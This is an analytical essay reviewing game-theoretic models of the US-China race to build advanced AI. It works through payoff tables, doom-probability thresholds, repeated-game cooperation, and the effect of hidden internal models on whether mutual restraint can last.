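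Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission when nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. Estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they prioritized speed. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations suggested that this was very unlikely, but some concern remained until the first test in 1945.

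Their example of the danger of secrecy is less convincing. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. This shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up an arms race, but the model is about a different risk, that states will neglect safety to develop a new technology first.

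Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If each state's work contributes to the danger, its precautions partly benefit its rival, so it takes fewer. If states know nothing about capabilities, enmity is 1 and both contribute equally to the danger, each chooses half the safety level it would if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless that level would have been more than it needed. This version seems closer to AI, because a company in second place also trains and releases powerful systems.

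In the model, when one state minds a disaster less, its rival also becomes less careful. The paper suggests that autocracies may be less averse to disaster than democracies, on the evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. The model cannot show whether this is true of the Chinese government and AI.

### Frustrated laggards

A state that is behind can also wait and learn. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states whose knowledge grows through three levels. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the third level can use the technology without risk of disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, with e below 1, so disaster is worse than losing.

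In Armstrong's model, a close race between teams that know each other's capability is always the most dangerous. But Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a race in which one side leads. In one of their examples, a state has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the best version it can build, and a 1 per cent chance if it deploys a version one level below its best. A laggard at the first level must either accept the 11 per cent risk or wait. If it catches up to the second level, it can deploy the first-level version at a risk of 1 per cent.

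The laggard gambles if enmity is high and its weaker technology has a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise it waits, and a gap between the rivals is then safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind give up, and those level with the leader can win honestly, but a runner slightly too far back can win only by cheating.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. When enmity is 0.3 and deploying the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, in the safest equilibrium both states hold back until they have learned more. Below about 17 per cent, they always deploy it. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions would make one less likely, because the states would already be deploying the technology. At high enmity, states already accept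 greater risks, so safety research is more likely to help.

These results are best cases because, where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk. Real rivals might end up in a worse one. The model also has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't be used to estimate how many months behind a dangerous laggard would be.

A leader might be able to get a laggard to leave the race by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a related paper by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the IAEA's help with civil nuclear technology.

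### The price of computing

Governments can influence a race by making computing power cheaper or more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can make the system harder to keep safe.

Whether expensive computing makes the race safer depends on three numbers, α, β and θ. Using c times as much computing power for safety multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by c^α, if performance stays constant. Using c times as much for performance multiplies performance by c^β. Multiplying performance by k divides the odds of avoiding a disaster by k^θ. Using c times as much computing power for both safety and performance therefore multiplies the odds by c^(α − θβ).

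For identical developers, a higher price for computing makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that α/β is 1. If θ is 2, doubling all spending multiplies the odds of safety by about 0.71, so cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.19, so cheaper computing makes the race safer. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, but it would be high if more capable systems were much harder to control.

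Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidies for one developer. A very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can do harm, even when it goes to the more careful developer, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. These results come from computer calculations at many sample values and are not proofs. The result for very large subsidies also assumes a fixed prize for winning, so a developer with no competition gains nothing by improving performance further.

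American limits on chip exports to China raise the cost of computing for one side only. None of these papers models such limits directly, but the results on subsidies and on frustrated laggards suggest that leaving China behind but still able to compete could be riskier than taking it out of the race, and possibly riskier than having no limits.

### Whether it is an arms race at all

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objected that calling AI an arms race assumes what has to be shown, which is that going faster pays. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace starts with a simple arms race. Two sides each own 10 units of wealth and can build a weapon for 1 unit. A side that builds alone takes everything the other owns. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything both sides have. If neither builds, each gets 0. The other payoffs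 are:

| Chance that building destroys everything | This side builds alone | Only the other side builds | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −10 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | −1 | −10 | −6 | Stag hunt |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | Harmony |

If p is the chance of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is negative when p is above 45 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each side wants to build only if the other does. Above 90 per cent, neither wants to build at all.

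Grace made up the payoffs to show how the game changes, and the thresholds depend heavily on them. If each side lost 100 units from destruction instead of 10, building alone would no longer be worthwhile once the risk reached about 8 per cent.

In another of Grace's examples, the best choice is to work only on safety, although the example is meant to look like a clear case for racing. An unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and a competitor that works only on safety reduces its own chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero. The result depends on half of the benefit of the safety work carrying over to the rival's system. Chinese developers could use safety methods that American companies publish, but they might not want to, and the methods might not suit their systems.

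Writing in Time in 2023, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may drown everyone, but each is tempted to sprint because they expect someone else to do it less carefully. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, adds that talk of an arms race helps win government support in the United States but gives China a reason to join one.

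Companies and governments are plainly racing, but *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race even when racing is against their interests, just as chess champions could play chess at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. Leaders use the race to justify imposing risks on other people and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless, and both arguments require that racing be in the racers' interests.

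Grace's examples show that an AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, but they do not show what American and Chinese leaders would gain or lose. With the payoffs in the table, a leader who puts the chance of destruction at 5 per cent is still in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by building.

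## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Two papers accept most of what supporters of racing believe but still argue that racing is a mistake. Other researchers have worked out how large the danger must be before a mutual pause can last.

### Arguments from the racers' own premises

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the thinking that humans do. A month later Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued against a race to superintelligence. They granted two premises of the case for racing:

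- The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. It also requires a way around nuclear deterrence.
- States act rationally, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both premises should expect a race to risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home, though they do not claim that either premise is true.

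The race could lead to war before either country built superintelligence. If superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the American project had got, or expected to win the race. But if China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and a project of that size would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win, it would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety. The United States would also have to stop China from stealing the research to keep its lead, but doing so would make an attack more tempting.

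Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the first premise makes it both worse and more likely. A system that could overpower every army would also threaten the country that built it. A decisive advantage also requires a sudden leap, which would leave little time to develop ways to control the system.

Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people at a company or in the security services a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. If the United States raced to protect democracy from China, winning the race might therefore end democracy at home.

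Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, their table gives 2 to the side that pauses and 0 to the side that races. That would make this a harmony game, but their text clearly describes a stag hunt, so the two numbers were probably swapped. With the numbers corrected, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that the other will pause is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent.

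That low figure depends on how much the two countries prefer a mutual pause to every other outcome. The game is a stag hunt as long as each considers racing alone worse than pausing together. The concentration of power and the risk of war both make racing alone less attractive. War remains a risk because a rival could attack even without an AI project of its own. The risk of losing control of AI matters less, because a country with no competitor can develop it more slowly.

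In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who controls it first, and some rival is racing or probably will. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs as their argument goes on.

| Stage of the argument | Both pause (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Pause alone (S) | Game |
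|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

At the second stage, they point out that AGI could cause a catastrophe even if it did what its owners wanted. The owners might use it to seize power, a rival might start a war to prevent that, or people might gradually hand over decisions to machines until they controlled nothing. Laws and agreements against such dangers take time, however fast the technology moves.

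A race also weakens technical safety research. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to study. But if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Many safety tests are also useful only if somebody can stop development when a system fails.

At the third stage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how large the prize for winning is. A system thirty steps along might dominate one at fifteen steps but not one at twenty-nine. The trailing side could also stay close by stealing the leader's model, and could sabotage the leader's data centres if it fell too far behind.

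They warn readers to look only at the order of the payoffs, but that order is enough to show that the argument is weakest at its last stage. The second stage makes mutual racing worse, but each side still does better by racing. After the third stage, a country does equally well by racing or pausing if its rival pauses, and better by racing if its rival races, so even slight doubt about the rival favours racing. The stag hunt appears only at the last stage, which assumes that cooperation is possible and worth more than the original comparison allowed. They could have relied less on that assumption if they had also lowered T, the payoff for racing while the rival pauses, at the second stage, since a country that races alone takes risks too.

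### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reduced the choice between racing and pausing to four numbers. In their model, two countries decide once and simultaneously. Pausing means developing AGI at the normal pace without neglecting safety. They assume that exactly one of the countries will build AGI.

- A is the value of building AGI first, and B is the value of coming second.
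- x is the chance that a country which pauses comes first anyway when the other races. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of the danger that racing creates. Both countries bear all of it if either one races.

Each country's average payoffs follow directly. The last two columns use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3.

| Outcome | Payoff | c = 1 | c = 2 |
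|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Race alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both race (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 4 |
| Pause alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 |

If the other country pauses, racing raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, which is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 in this example, but racing also subtracts c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt when it is less. A country that races against a rival that pauses gains 0.6 if c = 1 and loses 0.4 if c = 2.

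Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both cases. If one country races, the other loses 1.6 by pausing, because its chance of coming first falls from 0.5 to 0.3. But c is the same whether it pauses or races, because the rival has already created the danger. In this model, a greater danger therefore makes a mutual pause possible without making a mutual race any less stable.

### How sure a state has to be

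The RAND model also implies how confident a country must be that the other will pause before it should pause itself, though Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this. A country that pauses gives up 1.6 whatever the other does, but it avoids c only if the other pauses too. If q is the probability that the other will pause, the country should pause when q is greater than 1.6/c.

With c = 2, the country should pause only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will. The threshold falls to 40 per cent with c = 4 and to 10 per cent with c = 16. A danger just large enough to create a stag hunt changes very little in practice, because each government would need to be almost certain that the other would pause.

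A smaller prize has the same effect as a greater danger. If coming second were worth 6 instead of 2, the gain from racing would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. The game would then be a stag hunt with c = 1, and with c = 2 a country would need to be only 40 per cent sure that the other would pause. Making shortcuts less useful also helps. If a country that paused still had a 45 per cent chance of beating one that raced, the gain from racing in the original example would fall from 1.6 to 0.4.

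Much depends on the assumption that one reckless country is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model. If the danger instead lowers payoffs by 2 when one country races and by 4 when both do, mutual racing is worth 2 to each country, while pausing alone is worth 2.4. Each country then does better by pausing even if the other races. This makes the race a harmony game, in which neither country needs to trust the other.

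Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the outcome depends only on the first superintelligent system, a second racer adds danger mainly by making the first racer hurry. If any powerful system could escape control, each additional project adds another chance of catastrophe.

### The chance of doom that changes the game

The cost c combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. Many people have a view about the likelihood alone, so it helps to separate the two. Suppose nobody gains or loses if neither country builds superintelligence. A country that builds it has a probability p of causing doom, meaning human extinction or something comparable. Let W be the value of winning safely and D the loss from doom.

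Building alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD on average. When p is greater than W/(W + D), this value is below zero, so building alone is worse than a mutual pause and the game is a stag hunt.

- If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent.
- If doom is 9 times as bad, it is 10 per cent.
- If doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent.

Grace's 45 per cent fits the same formula, with winning valued at 9 and doom at minus 11. Disagreements about the chance of doom may therefore matter less than disagreements about how much worse doom would be than giving up victory. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. A government that put the chance of doom at 10 per cent would prefer a mutual pause if it thought doom more than nine times as bad as winning was good.

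The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country that builds alone cannot lose. People who want to race because a Chinese victory would be terrible still have an argument, because the fear of losing affects how much a country must trust its rival to pause before pausing itself. The next table gives the lowest probability of the rival pausing at which a country should pause too. It assumes that doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good and that each country wins half the time when both race.

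| Chance of doom | Losing is as bad as winning is good | Losing is as bad as doom |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race in any case | Race in any case |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Katzke and Futerman describe a government that belongs in the last column. It is concerned only with national survival, and regards being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. The United States would therefore go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

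### Four possible worlds

In the RAND model the countries are identical. Roussel and colleagues allow one to be ahead, and in their model a country that pauses can still win safely even when its rival races. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe subtracts C from each country's payoff. Losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, or 0 if the winner takes everything.

There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and none if the winner paused. Racing improves a country's odds of winning by an amount that depends on σ, a measure of how uncertain the technology is. When σ is low, a small advantage is nearly decisive.

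In a winner-takes-all race between two equal countries with σ = 0.1, each gets 0.5 on average if both pause, because each wins half the time. A country that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time and gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) on average. If the rival pauses, racing is therefore better than pausing only when C is below about 1.6. For example, racing gets 0.57 when C = 1 and 0.45 when C = 2.

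If the rival races, a country that pauses still wins 18 per cent of the time, and does so safely. A pause by one country therefore reduces the danger, which it cannot do in the RAND model. When C is above about 8.9, pausing is better than racing even if the rival races.

Roussel and colleagues call the resulting situations "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, they either both race or both pause. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Their formulas give these boundaries for two equal countries:

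| Winner's advantage | σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

A pause is easier to sustain when the prize is smaller or the technology is more uncertain. Uncertainty helps for the same reason that luck does in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

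The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that σ is again 0.1 and the winner takes everything. With C = 2, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a leader that pauses, so it races despite the extra danger. The leader could restore its 88 per cent chance by racing too, but it would then face a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe whenever it won, so it prefers to pause and have a 62 per cent chance of winning safely.

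With this gap, Subversion covers values of C from about 1.35 to 3.56. Below that range both countries race, and above it both pause. It takes a much greater fear of catastrophe to stop the laggard than the leader, because the laggard has little to lose by gambling. If the United States is the leader, its restraint alone would not stop China in this range. As with Armstrong's formula, nobody can convert the American lead in months into a gap in this model.

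The 15 per cent figure is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys about the overall danger from advanced AI, but the model uses it as the extra danger from racing and treats a pause as perfectly safe. If careful development still carried a 5 per cent risk, Preemption between two equal countries would end at about C = 2 instead of 1.6. A larger remaining risk would move that point higher, since a pause would achieve less.

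Even when both countries pause in this model, one of them eventually builds superintelligence and wins, so the word "moratorium" can mislead here too. The RAND model includes the same assumption. Only the calculation with W and D compares racing with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. An agreement to proceed carefully would still have to settle who comes first, or persuade both governments that coming first matters less than they think.

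### If the winner takes everything

The most direct challenge to these results is another mathematical model of the race, by the economist Tan (2025). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a greater shared danger does nothing to deter a race once it is under way.

In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying AGI. Deploying costs I. It succeeds with probability π and gives the winner a prize V, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

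- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose I is 1, D is 10 and π is one half. A state prefers deploying first to coming second if the prize is worth more than 2, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", in which both states hurry to deploy although each expects to lose by it. A worse disaster widens this region. If D rises to 100, the lower limit stays at 2 and the upper limit rises to 102.

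*The Nuclear Fallacy*, a January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing would accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster because they see certain defeat as worse. Nobody would build an ordinary product with the same chance of exploding.

Tan's algebra is correct and agrees with the RAND model, where c also drops out of the choice once the other side races. But Tan compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy and, like Nicholson's railway memorandum of 1903, leaves out the possibility that neither side goes ahead. With a prize of 8, deploying first is worth −2 and coming second is worth −5, so a state that expects its rival to deploy should go first. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better than either outcome.

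Tan defends the omission by arguing that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his model starts when the rival's acceleration is already the default. His defence and the Lowy Institute's conclusion both depend on how likely the rival is to stop, which mathematics cannot settle. With the payoffs in the doom table, a state facing a 50 per cent chance of doom should hold back if it is more than 38 per cent sure that its rival will too, even if it considers defeat as bad as doom. The Lowy Institute is right if the state thinks its rival will almost certainly build.

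The size of the prize is also disputed. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and a former White House official both argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that it depends on nuclear deterrence. In their view, even a rival with a large lead in AI cannot impose its will on a country that can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, summarises their view that AI could help find an enemy's weapons, but that physics and countermeasures would limit how much it could help. They accept that the prize would be enormous if AI did undermine deterrence.

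Tan would reduce the incentive by promising the loser a share of the prize. In the example with D = 10, the loser's share would have to be about 45 per cent to keep both states from deploying earlier than is best for them jointly, and the required share approaches half as the disaster gets worse. A country strong enough to dominate the world might not keep such a promise, so prize-sharing would work best where the winner's advantage is large but not overwhelming. Tan also suggests requiring a state to put up a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed an unsafe system. For full deterrence, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which he concedes is impossible in practice, and there is no authority over Washington and Beijing to collect it.

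### When governments doubt the danger, or disagree about it

A government that puts the chance of doom at one in a thousand is in a prisoner's dilemma unless it thinks doom is at least 999 times as bad as winning is good. Public statements suggest Washington gives more weight to winning than to the risk of doom. The White House's July 2025 AI plan called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race.

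Katzke and Futerman reply that a government cannot consistently expect a system to defeat every army and also treat it as an ordinary product. Their argument is stronger on how severe the danger is than on how likely it is. Officials could agree that an escaped superintelligence would be ruinous and still trust their engineers to prevent an escape. They would find it harder to dismiss the risk of war, because that risk comes from the rival's fear of being dominated and exists even if no one loses control of the AI.

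Roussel and colleagues answer by pointing to the rise in perceived danger since 2023, and they cite the new government institutes for AI safety as further evidence of it. The institutes suggest that governments take the danger more seriously than before. But a safety institute costs little and doesn't slow anyone's AI development, so creating one doesn't suggest that a government would prefer a mutual pause to winning.

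Disagreement between the two governments is harder to deal with, because one doubtful government is enough to cause a race that the other does not want. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same dangers and rewards. Suppose instead that American leaders put c at 2 and Chinese leaders put it at 1, with the other numbers as before. China then does better by racing whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer a mutual pause, but once it understands that China will race, it races too, because 4 is better than 2.4.

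Uncertainty about the rival's beliefs can have the same result even when both governments are worried. Suppose both put c at 2, but American officials see a 25 per cent chance that Chinese leaders privately think the danger is small. They can then be at most 75 per cent sure that China will pause, which is less than the 80 per cent they need. Chinese officials may reason in the same way about Washington. If they do, both countries would race even though both governments would rather stop.

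Tan identifies another kind of disagreement, in which each side trusts its own safety work more than the other's. Fear of catastrophe then gives each side a reason to hurry, because in his model the value of deploying first rises by D multiplied by the difference in the estimated chances of success. If a state gives itself a 60 per cent chance and its rival 40 per cent, and D is 10, this "saviour premium" is 2. That is more than the deployment cost of 1 in the earlier example, so the state would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even if the prize were worthless.

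The two sides cannot both be right that they are the safer one. Sharing safety methods and test results could bring their estimates closer and reduce the premium. Abraham and colleagues also recommend sharing information until both governments know the risks and each knows that the other knows. A government could still suspect that its rival was exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

Finally, a rival may seem certain to race whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do then, because they consider the case unrealistic. In July 2025 they argued that the two governments were not yet in a race to AGI as they define it, since public investment in frontier systems was fairly small and researchers still moved between the two countries. Their definition is narrow, since the companies were already competing hard. Even so, the argument supports their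 main reply, that starting to race gives a rival a reason to do the same and restraint can make the rival less likely to race.

The one-shot models leave out that influence because each side chooses without seeing what the other does. In the RAND example, American restraint cannot make China more likely to pause than Washington believed at the start.

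## Races in which each side can watch and answer the other

Every year, governments can choose again whether to race or pause, and each can respond to what the other has done. The chance to respond helps cooperation only if each side soon notices when the other speeds up, and if the race lasts long enough for a late response to hurt the side that sped up.

### The RAND game over many rounds

Abraham and colleagues extended their one-shot model to races in which each country can watch and respond to the other. In each round, both countries choose whether to race or pause. With probability p, nobody builds AGI in that round and the game continues. Otherwise one country builds it, both receive the payoffs of the one-shot model, and the game ends. If p is 0.9, the race lasts ten rounds on average.

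After every round without AGI, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both paused and D if both raced. If only one raced, it gets F and the other gets E.

Suppose first that each country fixes its choice at the start. Mutual pausing is then an equilibrium when

((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) × (1 − p)/p < C − F

The bracket on the left is the advantage a country gains by racing alone, minus the danger it creates. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3 as before, and c = 1, it equals 0.6. A pause can therefore last only if C exceeds F by more than 0.6 when p is 0.5, or by more than about 0.07 when p is 0.9. That seems unlikely, since a country that raced alone would probably have better products to sell in the meantime.

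The result changes if the countries can respond to each other. Under a rule called a grim trigger, both pause until one of them races, and from then on both race in every round. Rearranged, the condition for restraint in the RAND paper is

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by cheating, which is the danger c plus whatever the countries lose by racing together in the later rounds. The right side is what it gains from one round alone in front. Suppose C and D are both 1 and F is 1.5, so that a country racing alone earns more along the way. With fixed choices, a pause could never last at these values. With the grim trigger, a country that cheats loses 1, and its gain depends on how long the race is likely to be.

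| Chance that the race continues (p) | Average length | Gain from cheating | Does the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 1.05 | No |
| 0.75 | 4 rounds | 0.78 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.61 | Yes |

In a long race, a side that cheats gains little from its one-round head start, because AGI will probably not arrive in that round. But cheating starts a race that makes AGI dangerous whenever it arrives.

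The threat works only if the other country notices the cheating soon enough. If p is 0.9 and the rival needs two rounds instead of one to discover the cheating, the gain from cheating rises from 0.61 to about 1.16. That is more than the loss from cheating, so the pause fails. Abraham and colleagues make the same point in general terms and recommend verification for that reason.

A known end date would also undermine the threat. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, both countries race in the last round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The RAND model avoids this by keeping p constant, but AGI probably becomes more likely as research accumulates. With the numbers above, the pause fails once the chance of AGI in a single round exceeds about 45 per cent. A government that expected the pause to fail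 would have less reason to hold back before then.

### Development that keeps pace with safety

Countries and companies can also slow down without stopping. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied this case in September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development. Their model has two firms and runs in continuous time:

- Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
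- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.
- While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The chance of this per year is the hazard, and it may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety.
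- A firm's profits grow at a rate α from its own progress and shrink at a rate β from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always moves at full speed. A pacing firm that is behind races until it draws level. A pacing firm that is ahead chooses the best moment to hold back and let the other catch up, unless no moment is worth the wait. Once level, the two firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up.

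Some algebra shows when pacing pays better. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and λ a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two level firms that pace have profits growing at g(α − β) and face no danger, so each dollar of current yearly profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If they race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, and the value is 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). The first is at least as large as the second when

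λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose safety advances at half the speed of racing, so that g is 0.5, and α − β is 0.04. Profits then grow by 4 per cent a year under racing and by 2 per cent under pacing. Whatever the discount rate, pacing pays at least as well as racing if racing carries a hazard of 2 per cent a year or more.

### Three levels of danger

The equilibria depend on where the hazard lies between two limits. The last column gives the limits for g = 0.5, α = 0.08 and β = 0.04. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh first convert it into the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

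| Hazard | What can last | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 2% a year |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing | 2% to 4% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Above 4% a year |

In the lowest range, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the game resembles deadlock. In the middle range, it resembles a stag hunt.

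The upper limit contains α alone because the leader can remove the danger by slowing down on its own. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so this works for as long as the leader stays ahead. If it slows to the safe speed while its rival races on, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is 4 per cent in the example, and gets no relief from the rival's progress. When the hazard is above 4 per cent, a short period of restraint is worth the lost growth even against a rival that never slows down.

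None of the three ranges is a prisoner's dilemma. Two firms that start even at the threshold can keep to the safe pace whenever both would profit from it, because neither can speed up without the other seeing. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a version of this for more general profits, using the same threat as in the RAND paper. Both firms keep to the safe pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race for ever.

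Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits in the example fall from 2 and 4 per cent to 0.8 and 1.6 per cent, because pacing firms give up less growth. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could backfire by giving states a reason to deploy sooner. In this model, safety research advances a line that both firms can follow, which raises the reward for waiting.

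Firms that are already far above the threshold when they pause must live with the danger for years while safety catches up. With a hazard of 3 per cent and a discount rate of 5 per cent, two firms level with each other would accept a wait of up to about 6.4 years. If safety research needed longer than that, they would race, although both would have preferred to pace from the start. An agreement may therefore be worth less to both sides if it comes late.

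The players in this model are firms that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh write in a footnote that they think their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition", but they don't develop the idea. States differ from firms in at least two relevant ways. They would take the deaths in a disaster into account, which makes restraint more attractive, and they fear each other's progress more, which means a higher β. Intense rivalry makes mutual restraint worth more, because each side's racing cancels most of the other's gains from racing. But it also widens the range in which both need to expect restraint from the other. If β rises from 0.04 to 0.07 while α stays at 0.08, the lower limit of that range falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent and the upper limit stays at 4 per cent.

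The pacing strategy requires the leader to let the follower catch up. For the United States, that would mean giving up its lead over China, a political drawback that profits don't reflect.

### Hidden models

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. To reflect this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, which is when the rival first sees it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that it keeps, because the rival cannot catch up even at full speed once it finds out. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, which makes secret racing more tempting.

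Below the lower limit, no delay is short enough to sustain pacing, and above the upper limit pacing can survive any delay. Between the two there is a longest delay at which pacing can still hold. Their formula gives these values for the same example, again with a discount rate of 5 per cent:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 1.7 years |
| 2.5% | 8.9 years |
| 3% | 20 years |

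These delays are long only because the example assumes slow growth. If every rate were ten times as high, with profits from racing growing at 40 per cent a year and hazards of 20 to 40 per cent, the delays would be a tenth as long. A hazard of 21 per cent would then allow a delay of only about two months. So secrecy does the most harm when the technology moves fast and the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

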